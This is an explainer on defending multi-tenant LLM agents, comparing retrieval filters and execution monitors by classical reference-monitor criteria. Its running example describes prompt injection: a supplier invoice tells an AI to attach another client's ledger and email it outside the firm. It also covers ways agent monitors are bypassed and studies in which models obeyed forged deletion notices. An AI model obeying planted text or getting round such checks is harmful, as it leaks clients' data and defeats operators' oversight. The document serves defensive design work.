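# Retrieval scoping and execution monitoring as advisory defences in LLM agent pipelines

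## What do retrieval scoping and execution monitoring do in an agent pipeline?

Retrieval scoping and execution monitoring are defences for systems in which one AI agent works with many customers' data. Retrieval scoping lets the agent's language model receive only the documents and records that the user is allowed to see. Execution monitoring checks whether the actions the agent requests, and their results, are acceptable, and returns a verdict such as allow, flag or deny. A defence is advisory if the action can go ahead whatever the verdict.

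An agent here means a large language model (LLM) together with the software that carries out the actions specified in the text it generates. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) distinguishes agentic AI, which can plan and take actions without human intervention, from generative AI, which produces content for people to use. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that running a separate copy of the whole system for each customer makes the cost grow with the number of customers rather than with actual use, which gives companies with many customers a strong reason to share one system. On a shared system, a tenant is one customer or business unit whose data must stay separate from that of the others.

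The example throughout is an invented bookkeeping firm whose agent serves three clients, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Each client is a tenant. One bookkeeper looks after Alder and Birch, and a colleague looks after Cedar. While working on Alder, the first bookkeeper asks the agent to check Alder's September supplier invoices against the payments made and to email a summary to Alder's finance manager.

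### One request from login to result

When the bookkeeper logs in, the firm's identity service issues a signed token for her session. The server uses this token to work out who she is and which tenants she may act for. She is the principal, the authenticated person or service on whose behalf the agent acts. Her entitlement is everything she may read or change, in this case the books of Alder and Birch. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the token carries the entitlement as a set of tenant groups. Most users have only a few groups, but people who manage whole portfolios have many more. Every later step relies on this mapping from login to tenants, and Arceo and Narsing list its correctness among their assumptions.

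Her request goes to the harness, the software that gives the model its context, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, and a bookkeeping agent could work in much the same way. The harness assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message. It labels each message with a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it.

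The prompt does not yet contain Alder's invoices, so the system has to fetch them. A common technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for which Arceo and Narsing cite a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. The system searches a collection for passages relevant to the request, adds the best matches to the prompt and lets the model answer from them. In one common form, software splits the documents into passages beforehand and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have nearby vectors. It also converts the query into a vector and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. Other systems match keywords or combine the two methods.

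None of these methods checks permission on its own. Permission depends on who is asking for which document, but a similarity score depends only on the query and the text. Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorization gap. Suppose Alder and Cedar use the same haulage company, so their September invoices share a layout, a supplier and most of their wording. A search over the firm's whole collection could easily rank one of Cedar's invoices above some of Alder's.

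Retrieval scoping adds a condition to the search at this point. A passage must be permitted as well as relevant before the model can receive it, which excludes Cedar's invoice. Arceo and Narsing treat the model as a component that may leak anything it receives, so in their design the isolation has to happen before the harness copies passages into the model's context.

The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request containing a tool name and argument values. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request. Many companies connect agents to other software using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Under its *Tools* specification (2026), each tool has a name and a schema listing the arguments it accepts. The harness gets the list of tools from a server, the model selects one and fills in the arguments, and the harness sends the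 call. For the bookkeeper's request, the model might call a payment lookup with the values "Alder" and "September", and later an email tool with a recipient, a text and perhaps an attachment.

Baig and colleagues stress that the model generates the argument values from everything in its context, including whatever the search has just retrieved. The bookkeeper did not type the recipient's address into a form, and her login does not determine it.

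An execution monitor examines a tool call before it runs, the result afterwards, or the record of the whole run, depending on its design. This is separate from deciding which tools the agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes exposing a tool to an agent from authorizing a particular call with particular values. A schema can reject a recipient field that contains no valid address, but it cannot check whether a valid address belongs to Alder's finance manager or to a stranger. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

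After the tool runs, the harness adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The payment records therefore enter the context through a tool rather than the document search, so a scoping filter must also check tool results to cover everything the model reads. The model may then request another tool, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. If the bookkeeper asks a follow-up question, the harness sends the earlier conversation with it, so text that entered the context for one step can influence actions much later.

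Arceo and Narsing write a run of this kind as a sequence:

i₁, φ₁, r₁, i₂, φ₂, r₂, …, iₙ, ∅, rₙ

Each i is an inference step, in which the model processes its context, each φ is a tool call, and each r is a response. The last inference step requests no tool, which the symbol ∅ marks, and the run ends with the response rₙ. Retrieval scoping limits the data that can feed an inference step, and execution monitoring examines the tool calls and the responses to them. Neither controls how the model turns the text it has received into a choice of action.

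### Prompt injection

That uncontrolled step matters because outsiders write some of the text the model reads, such as the haulage company's PDF invoice. Suppose the invoice's small print contains an instruction for any AI assistant to open Birch's latest ledger, attach it to the summary and copy the email to an address outside the firm. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in order to change what the model does.

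In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score candidates' CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may act on the hidden line as an instruction. Practitioners call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never has direct access to the system.

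David C's title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant only for data, such as a name on a web form. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never interprets the field as a command. David C argues that LLMs offer no equivalent. The model predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from all of the text so far, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Training makes the model weigh messages differently according to their role labels in the prompt, but the labels do not enforce a boundary either.

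Developers can make prompt injection harder if they try to detect attempts, mark external text as data, or train the model to prioritise its proper instructions. David C regards these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks it very possible that developers will never prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. He advises relying more on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also recommends logging tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so a run of failed calls may reveal one early.

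In the bookkeeping example, retrieval scoping correctly lets the poisoned invoice through, because the invoice belongs to Alder, the bookkeeper may read it, and she cannot complete her task without it. The filter checks whose document it is, but not whether the contents are safe for a model to read.

David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This would block the attack, because the haulage company has no right to open Birch's ledger or send email from the firm. But applied literally, the rule would also stop the agent from comparing the invoice with Alder's payment records, which is its job. The firm would have to split the work so that the part of the system that reads the invoice can access nothing else.

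### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older name, the "confused deputy", for a program that misuses its authority for somebody else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

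No component had broken a rule. Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority to write the user's output and the company's authority to write the statistics, and it couldn't keep them apart. He rejects the obvious repairs. Barring the compiler from writing into SYSX might block users who had a legitimate reason to put output there, and barring only that one file name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed. He prefers what he calls a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write with that instead of the company's permission.

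The bookkeeper's agent is in a similar position. It has her authority over two clients' books and the firm's permission to send email, and the haulage company's text is in the same context as her request. Baig and colleagues call this kind of agent a "stochastic deputy" and give three conditions for one. It has authority over more resources than the request involves, and selects which to use. It selects them by a process that isn't guaranteed to be correct, so the same input may lead to different choices. It receives instructions and data over a single channel.

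The last of these conditions undermines remedies that rely on the deputy to keep track of whose authority it is using. David C makes the same point when he calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". The part of Hardy's proposal that does not depend on the deputy's judgement still works. If the harness gives the agent access only to Alder's books during the task, no wording in an invoice can give it access to Birch's.

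### Three questions about one action

This leads to a distinction that both defences depend on. The bookkeeper's entitlement covers Alder and Birch. The task scope is the part of the entitlement that the present task needs, here Alder's September invoices and payments and the address of its finance manager. A login establishes the entitlement and does not establish the task scope. Baig and colleagues express what a successful injection can reach, for a principal p with the set of entitled tenants E(p), as

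Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every tenant t in E(p)

where Rows(t) is all the data of tenant t. This describes a service that lets the caller name a tenant and checks the name against the entitlement. For the bookkeeper the result is all of Alder's data plus all of Birch's. Cedar's data stays out of reach, but the fact that she is working on Alder makes no difference.

The same gap exists for actions that change something. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The firm's payment rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract, so the renewal falls outside its task. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC later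 gave related advice, recommending on 20 August 2026 that organisations limit each agent's credentials to those the task requires.

Anyone checking the bookkeeping agent therefore has to ask whether she may read the data, whether the task needs it, and whether the agent may send it to the intended destination. Four actions from the example show that the answers can differ.

| Action by the agent | May she read this? | Does the task need it? | May the agent send it there? |
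|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the Alder summary to Alder's finance manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieves one of Cedar's invoices | No | No | Nothing sent |
| Opens Birch's ledger | Yes | No | Nothing sent |
| Emails the Alder summary to the address in the small print | Yes | Yes | No |

Retrieval scoping is meant to determine whether a user may read a document, and it can do this well because the login and the document's ownership provide the necessary information. It is harder to determine whether the task requires the document. If the user may read files from two clients, Alder and Birch, a filter based on her permissions treats both alike, even when she is working only for Alder. The firm could also give the filter the current client, which would exclude Birch's files but still admit Alder's payroll when the task concerns only supplier invoices. Retrieval scoping cannot check where the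 data may go, because there is no recipient yet at the time of the search.

OpenAI makes a related point about an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read sensitive records, and these could still leave through other permitted paths.

Execution monitoring is mainly meant to answer the other two questions, whether the task needs an action and whether data may go to a given destination. A monitor can also check whether the bookkeeper may read a record, but if it examines only the results of tool calls, the record has already left the database by the time of the check. The stray email is probably easier to catch, provided the firm keeps a list of proper recipients for each client. An unneeded read of Birch's ledger is harder to catch because the bookkeeper is allowed to open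 the ledger and regularly does, which makes the call look like ordinary work. To flag it, the monitor would need the information that this morning's task concerns only Alder.

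## What makes a defence advisory instead of a hard gate?

A check is a hard gate if it sits outside the model on every path to the action and the action cannot happen without its approval. It is advisory if the agent can skip it, ignore its verdict or act before the verdict arrives. The distinction doesn't depend on how well the check judges. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's monitor correctly finds that the Alder task gives the agent no reason to open Birch's ledger, and returns "deny". If the monitor is a hard gate, the ledger stays closed. If it is advisory, the agent can still open the ledger, and the verdict may only go into a log that somebody reads later.

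*EviACT* (2026) tested an agent that fixes software bugs, varying only whether failed checks could block it or just advise it. The checks covered, for example, whether a proposed patch applied and the program still built. The researchers ran the agent on the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real bugs. In three runs, a failed check blocked the agent's next step, and in three others, the same checks only added their results to the agent's context. The agent resolved an average of 81.0% of the problems with blocking and 72.7% with advice alone. By majority vote over the runs, it solved 42 problems only with blocking and 11 only with advice. These are the developers' own measurements. Nobody was attacking the agent, so the results don't show how large the gap would be if someone tried to persuade it to ignore the advice.

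### The reference monitor

The classical standard for such checks comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson asked what would protect such a machine from a malicious user who could write programs on it. The hardware of the time already confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system needed to reach all of memory, so it usually ran with this protection suspended. It also performed services for user programs, and on most machines a service routine could not identify its caller. An attacker could therefore bypass the memory protection by getting the operating system to fetch the data for him, much as Hardy's user got the compiler to overwrite the billing file.

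Anderson's remedy was a reference monitor, which compares every access a program proposes with a list of the accesses authorized for the user on whose behalf it runs. He set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement it:

- It must be tamper-proof, because nobody could certify a system whose checks someone can alter.
- The system must always invoke it, for every program including the operating system.
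- It must be small enough for people to establish by analysis and testing that it is correct.

Operating systems at the time had 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson thought it was virtually impossible to validate one. He wanted to put the parts that matter for security in a small, separate kernel.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement to check every access to every object. The requirement applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were wary of reusing earlier checks to save time, since permissions may have changed. If the firm reassigns Birch to another bookkeeper at noon, a harness that relies on the morning's check will keep giving the previous bookkeeper access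 to Birch's books.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user who is mistakenly left off a list of permitted users is refused access and complains, whereas an intruder who is mistakenly left off a list of forbidden users gets in, and perhaps nobody notices.

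### Four tests

Applied to an agent, these principles lead to four questions about any check:

1. Does every path to the data or action pass the check?
2. Can the model or an attacker change what the check relies on?
3. Does the action wait for the verdict?
4. Does an error mean refusal?

The question about paths is about complete mediation. The question about changes is about Anderson's tamper-proofing, extended to cover a check's inputs as well as its code, because the inputs are often easier for an attacker to alter. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which audits agent defences by Anderson's criteria, makes this point about monitors that are language models. Such a monitor is outside the agent, but an attacker may still be able to influence it through its input, which contains the text of the action it judges.

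Anderson's wording implies that an action waits for the verdict, since his monitor examines a *proposed* access. This is a separate question here because many agent monitors examine an action only after it has happened. The question about errors extends fail-safe defaults from design mistakes to operational failures. A check that crashes or times out fails open if the action proceeds and fails closed if the system refuses the action.

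The list omits Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small because it concerns how anyone can be confident of the answers, but it still matters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which uses his three requirements as a checklist, notes that verifiability is harder to achieve when an LLM writes the policy.

### Five defences compared

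The answers below assume a sensible configuration and show where they depend on one.

| Defence | Does every path pass it? | Can the model or an attacker change what it relies on? | Does the action wait? | Does an error mean refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | No | Yes, with other text in the context | No | No |
| Search filter applied by the client | Only searches through that client | Yes, if the model supplies the tenant | Yes, in that client | No, if an unfiltered search returns everything |
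| Filter inside the database | All reads from that database | No, if the tenant comes from the login | Yes | Yes, if no tenant means no rows |
| Alert on a log | Only actions the log records | Depends on who can write to the log | No | No |
| Veto before a tool runs | Only calls that go through the veto | No, if the rules stay outside the model | Yes | Only if the harness treats an error as a denial |

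A rule in the system prompt is advisory when no separate check enforces it. For example, the operator might tell the agent never to open the books of a client other than the one in the task. The model reads this rule as text, alongside a haulage company's invoice, and decides what to do. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that puts constraints into the prompt and calls this part advisory because the model "remains the final arbiter". Its developers say the prompt rules work in about 95% of cases, and they add a separate layer that rejects forbidden tool calls at runtime.

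*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested 15 models whose system prompt granted read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. Forged notices in the agent's memory ordered a deletion. The models issued a delete call in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. The prompt evidently helped, but it could not block the calls the models did issue.

Prompt rules are still common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems and found that 14 let users specify policies. They write that production systems default to natural-language files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, because formal policy languages are too hard for ordinary users. They contrast these files, which depend on the model to comply, with a rule that permits reading only under a named project directory, which software can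 check at every file access.

With a search filter applied by the client, the firm's application adds the condition "tenant is Alder" to each query before sending it to a search service that would also return results without it. A second tool or an old script with the same credentials gets unfiltered results, and so does the application itself if a bug drops the condition. Such a filter is good at preventing accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder accept that features of this kind may prevent all but deliberate breaches, but consider it a mistake to claim that they provide security.

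The database can add the tenant condition itself and take the tenant from the authenticated session. Saltzer and Schroeder call this general arrangement a protected subsystem, a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data directly and everyone else must use specified entry points. The model can then write any query and still receive none of Cedar's rows. If a fault leaves the session without a tenant, the database should return nothing.

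**An alert on a log.** The alert comes after the ledger has been read, even if it is always right and arrives within a second. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls this mode "purely detective" and adds that a company has no other option when it uses a third party's agent service that exposes logs but no point at which to intercept an action.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a breach could replace prevention. It can when knowing about the loss lets the owners make it harmless. Their example is a tactical plan, which its owners can replace with a new one. Birch cannot replace its accounts in that way. They also warn that a clever attacker may undo the record.

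The harness, or a proxy next to it, can hold each tool call until a check approves it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor called ARM that runs in a separate process as the only proxy between the model's client and the tool server. Each call passes through four layers of deterministic checks, and a denial from any layer stops it. The paper claims all three of Anderson's properties for ARM, though its claim of complete mediation assumes that the deployment has no other route to the tools.

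The assumption that every action passes through the gate can easily fail. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors at the point where the harness dispatches tools observe only the actions an agent declares. If the bookkeeping agent may run scripts, the monitor can approve the call that starts a script and never detect the network connection the script opens. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) treats mediation as something operators have to establish in the deployment. It supplies a program that scans source code for calls that go around the gate, but the program misses calls whose target the software chooses at runtime. Its stronger demonstration runs the tool on an isolated network, where a connection that has not passed the gate fails. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) blocks routes around the gate by making cloud services reject any change attempted with credentials other than the broker's.

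A check that runs before the tool call is still advisory if the harness ignores its result. In his audit of agent frameworks, Mellafe Zuvic found callback hooks in LangChain that let developers observe a call but do not provide a mandatory veto. A mandatory veto can also include advice. The rules in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) may return corrective feedback so that the agent can try again, but they block the call permanently once the agent runs out of retries.

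### A gate for reads says nothing about later actions

The database filter is the strongest of the five against the bookkeeping firm's main worry, one client seeing another's records. But it does nothing about the stray email to the address in the small print, because that goes out through a different system. The four tests therefore apply to a check together with a particular action, so the filter should be described as a hard gate for reads from this database, not just as a hard gate.

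Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction in 1975. They separated controlling the release of information from what they called putting strings on it, which means keeping some control over its use afterwards. Their example is a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but should not pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They knew of few systems that attempted such control. One, ADEPT, labelled each output file with the highest classification the program had encountered while running. An agent harness could similarly label the summary as Alder's and compare the label with the recipient before sending it.

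Leong's experiments show the limit of a gate on actions. He gave the agent a signed token that named the files it could change and had an external monitor check each deletion against the token. No file outside a token's scope disappeared in 1,350 sandbox trials, but 750 of these ended before any model call because the monitor rejected forged or otherwise invalid records. In 83 cases, an attempted deletion was aimed outside the scope. Of these, 34 used symbolic links (files that point to another location), and comparing only the path text would have let them through.

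But when a deputy held a valid token, it induced deletions *inside* the scope in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor correctly allowed these deletions because the token covered the files and it had no rule about whether the user wanted them deleted. Leong presents the test as evidence that the checks function as designed, not as an estimate of how well they would work against an attacker who adapts.

### Roots in the Model Context Protocol

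The "roots" feature of the Model Context Protocol is advisory by design, although it looks like a limit on what a tool can reach. The client, on the agent's side, can send a server a list of roots, which are directories it identifies as relevant. The bookkeeping firm could name Alder's folder as the only root for a server that reads files. An earlier version of the specification introduced roots as defining "the boundaries of where servers can operate", but stated only that servers SHOULD respect them. In standards documents, SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason, while MUST marks an absolute requirement.

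Model Context Protocol's *client concepts* (2025) explains that the specification does not require servers to enforce the limits set by roots, because servers run code that the client cannot control. The page describes roots as a means of coordination that can prevent accidents with trusted servers, "not a security boundary".

The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, no longer describes roots in terms of boundaries. It calls them "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism", keeps the SHOULD wording and adds that the protocol does not enforce them. It also deprecates roots, which will stay in the specification for at least twelve months, and Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) advises new implementations not to adopt them. The proposal behind the deprecation, Model Context Protocol's *2577 deprecate roots sampling and logging*, cites low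 adoption and the vagueness of a limit that servers need not respect.

Developers are supposed to pass directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration instead. None of these enforces the limit by itself. The model fills in tool parameters, so text in an invoice might lead it to change "Alder" to "Birch". Server configuration is safer because the model does not write it, but the server still has to enforce it. The firm could also run the server under an operating-system account that can open only Alder's folder, so that the operating system would block access to Birch's files whatever the server did.

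### Advisory is not the same as probabilistic

A defence is advisory if the harness can carry out an action despite the defence's verdict against it, however accurate that verdict is. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) places an LLM classifier in front of an agent to judge whether each request falls within the agent's intended functions. The classifier can make mistakes, but it is still a hard gate if the harness blocks every request it rejects. A rule that compares an email's recipient with a list of Alder's contacts makes no mistakes about who is on the list, but it is advisory if the harness logs a mismatch and sends the email anyway.

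An attacker does not have to get past a rule that only logs, but he needs a false approval from a classifier that blocks. He is more likely to get one than he would be against the contact list, because he writes part of the classifier's input.

Some authors reserve the word "boundary" for deterministic checks, which always give the same verdict on the same input. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, start from the same premise as David C, that nothing inside a model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. A filter that separates the two by their content must rely on how the text looks, and an attacker can write text that looks right. They conclude that some attacker text has a nonzero chance of getting past any learned filter, including LLM "guardians" that read the same text. Even a 5% success rate concerns them,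 since one successful attack may be enough to leak a credential.

The argument establishes that the probability is not zero, and leaves its size open. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why a small value may not help much. A monitor that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time leaves 1% for attackers to exploit, and they can search for inputs that fall into it. Even without a search, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

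1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A firm that notices the failed attempts and cuts the attacker off early does better than this.

*A2AS* (2025) uses the term "security boundaries" more loosely, for tags placed around external text inside the model's context. The tags identify the text's source, but their effect depends on how the model interprets them, so they are advisory under the four tests.

Authors also disagree about how to classify defences in which an LLM writes the rules and ordinary software enforces them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) counts these defences as probabilistic, while *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) considers them deterministic once the set of rules is fixed. It seems more useful to ask where errors arise. The software applies a fixed rule exactly, but the LLM may have written the rule incorrectly or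 left it out. Wang and colleagues cite a system called AgentSpec whose LLM produced only about 71% of the necessary rules, so the software could not enforce the rest.

Exact checks also have limits. Bhattarai and Vu prove that their gate never executes a denied action, provided that it is correctly implemented and every action passes through it. Under those conditions, the result almost follows from the definition of a gate. *Stop Means Stop* responds to the same objection to its own proof by reporting that working through the conditions exposed two bugs in the implementation.

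The rule itself is harder to write. *Kairos* observes that whether an action is authorized often depends on where some data came from and on the user's intent, which a monitor can only approximate. A monitor limited to yes or no must then refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. Even if the bookkeeping firm has only a fallible classifier to judge whether the Alder task needs Birch's ledger, it can keep the ledger closed until the classifier approves.

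## How is retrieval limited to one tenant's data?

Whether the bookkeeper may read a document is the easiest of the questions about an action to turn into an exact rule. Arceo and Narsing define the documents that a secure search may return as

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

D is the whole collection, q the query, u the user and θ a minimum relevance score. P is the access policy, which returns permit or deny for each pair of user and document.

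P permits the bookkeeper to retrieve both Alder's and Birch's documents. To limit a search to one client, the firm could have her pick that client in the interface before she starts. The server would check that she is entitled to the client's documents, then add her choice to the condition for the whole session. The model would not be able to change it.

This set is the same whichever condition the system applies first. But most searches return a fixed number of best matches, k, instead of everything above a threshold, and then the order matters. If the system searches only Alder's documents for the five best matches, it always finds five, provided Alder has that many. If it searches the whole collection first, all five may belong to Cedar, and nothing remains once the system discards them.

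### From upload to filtered search

Arceo and Narsing attach the tenant's attributes to each document when it arrives. The software then cuts the document into passages, or chunks, which inherit those attributes. The haulage company's September invoice to Alder might become three chunks, each labelled "Alder". A memo comparing Alder's and Birch's haulage costs has no single correct label. The firm could split the memo or require permission for both clients. If it labelled the memo only "Alder", anyone with access to Alder's books could read Birch's figures.

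Arceo and Narsing built their design into OGX, an open-source framework for running agents that was formerly called Llama Stack. OGX bases the filter on the user's login token, translating its claims into attributes such as roles, teams and projects. A rule can permit access if the user owns a resource or has matching attributes, and the server denies access unless a rule permits it. Application code doesn't have to contain tenant names.

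OGX uses these attributes at three points. It first checks whether the user may call the requested interface, and then whether she may use the document store she named. If either check fails, the request ends before the model runs, which also saves compute. When the server reads from storage, it builds a query filter from her attributes.

### Where to apply the filter

A company can give each tenant a separate index, the data structure that a search runs on. It can also put all tenants in one shared index and have the search engine filter by tenant, which engineers call predicate pushdown because the filter moves down into the engine. Or it can search the shared index without a filter and discard other tenants' chunks afterwards.

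| | Separate index per tenant | Filter inside the search engine | Filter after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The search cannot reach chunks outside the chosen index | No forbidden chunk leaves the engine | No forbidden chunk gets past the filter |
| Typical failure | The request goes to the wrong index | The query lacks the condition or has the wrong tenant | Some code path omits the filter or uses the text before filtering |
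| Speed | Fast, but a user with several tenants needs several searches | Small overhead, more if the engine has to search deeper | Small overhead, but the search needs many more candidates |
| Storage | One copy of data with one owner, several of shared data | One copy | One copy |
| Retrieval recall | Unaffected by other tenants | Depends on when the engine filters | Falls with the tenant's share of the index |

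Separate storage also makes it easy to remove a departing tenant. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that gives each tenant its own schema (a named group of tables in a PostgreSQL database), so that one command deletes all of the tenant's data.

Filters inside the engine are harder to assess because of how vector indexes work. A common type, HNSW, is a graph in which each vector links to some similar ones. The search moves from vector to vector towards the query, keeping a list of the best candidates so far. It is fast because it examines only a small part of the collection, but it can miss good matches. If the graph contains every tenant's vectors, the path to Alder's invoices may run through Cedar's. The engine can apply the tenant filter during the search, which works best with an index designed for it, or drop other tenants' rows after the search finishes.

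*Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026) explains that PostgreSQL's vector index returns row identifiers, and the database then fetches those rows and can filter them further within the same statement. Cedar's rows stay inside the database in either case, but recall may suffer. Sources disagree about whether pgvector, the extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, has this problem. Arceo and Narsing recommend it as one of several backends that filter during the search and keep recall perfect at any size. In *HoneyBee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) use pgvector with PostgreSQL's row-level security as their example of filtering after the search, which gives poor recall for users who may see only a small part of the data. Arceo and Narsing measured recall at different sizes with another extension, sqlite-vec, so their results don't settle the matter. A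 company that uses pgvector would do well to measure recall for its smallest tenants.

A further weakness of filtering after the search is that other software may already have received the text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a quick search finds candidates and a second model, the reranker, puts them in a better order. If the firm filters after reranking, it sends Cedar's invoices to the reranker, which may be another company's service.

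Namboothiri found that the retrieve-then-filter pattern exposed unauthorized context in 86.1% of basic queries, according to *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems. Arceo and Narsing also filtered after the search but found no leaks. The two studies probably differ in what counts as exposure and in how much happens before the filter runs.

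### How much late filtering loses

Suppose the bookkeeping firm grows until Alder owns only 1% of the chunks. All the clients have similar haulage invoices, so every chunk is equally relevant to the bookkeeper's query, and the 25 best candidates are in effect a random draw. The average number that belong to Alder is

25 × 0.01 = 0.25

The probability that none of the 25 candidates is permitted is 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78. The model would then receive no invoices and might well tell the bookkeeper that Alder had none in September. To get five permitted chunks on average, the search would need to retrieve 500 candidates.

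Zhong and colleagues use the same reasoning in their model of recall. While recall is low, it is roughly

recall ≈ e × s / k

where e is the number of candidates the search keeps, s the share of the index that the user may read, and k the number of results wanted. For the example this gives 25 × 0.01 / 5 = 0.05. Recall levels off as it gets higher, and they fit a curve to that part. A deeper search helps, but its time grows about linearly with e, and they give 1,000 as a typical upper limit for e in databases like pgvector. A tenant with 0.1% of the chunks would need 5,000 candidates.

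Arceo and Narsing measured the effect in sqlite-vec by fetching five candidates for every result they wanted. Recall@5 is recall when the search returns five results.

| Chunks in the index | Recall@5 | Time added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

All four recall values exactly match what the formula gives for 25 candidates and a tenant who owns 20 chunks at every index size. The fall in recall therefore probably reflects the tenant's shrinking share of the index, not the size of the index itself. A tenant who owns a third of 50,000 equally relevant chunks could expect about eight permitted chunks among 25 candidates, which is enough.

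Assuming equal relevance is pessimistic, since a query that mentions Alder by name should rank Alder's documents higher. But a company that tests only for leaks would miss the problem, because the filter leaked nothing at any size, and even a filter that returns no documents would pass.

### Partitioned indexes

Separate indexes avoid this loss, but their main drawback is the extra storage they need, because a chunk that several groups may read has to go into several indexes. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with artificial permissions for 1,000 users in 100 roles. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a single shared index, depending on how the roles overlapped, though their introduction mentions a case of 27 times. One index per user took up to 408 times as much as the shared index.

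Their system, HoneyBee, takes an approach in between. It starts with one partition that holds everything, then repeatedly moves roles from the largest partition into a new one until it has used up a storage budget. Each time, it chooses the roles with the largest predicted gain in speed per unit of extra storage. Searches ran up to six times faster than with PostgreSQL's row-level security on a shared index, using 1.4 times the storage. Partitioning also improves recall, but most partitions still contain documents that some of their users aren't allowed to read, so security still depends on filtering the results.

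Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, divide the data more finely, into blocks whose vectors can all be read by exactly the same roles. Their system copies blocks where the storage budget allows and merges them otherwise. It builds graph indexes only for large groups, because comparing the query with every vector is faster for small ones. A search starts with the indexes that contain only vectors the user may read, then uses the distances found there to shorten the search of the mixed indexes. In their own tests on three datasets, with users who each had one role, the system was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee. They add that a single index with a filter is more efficient for users who may read most of the data.

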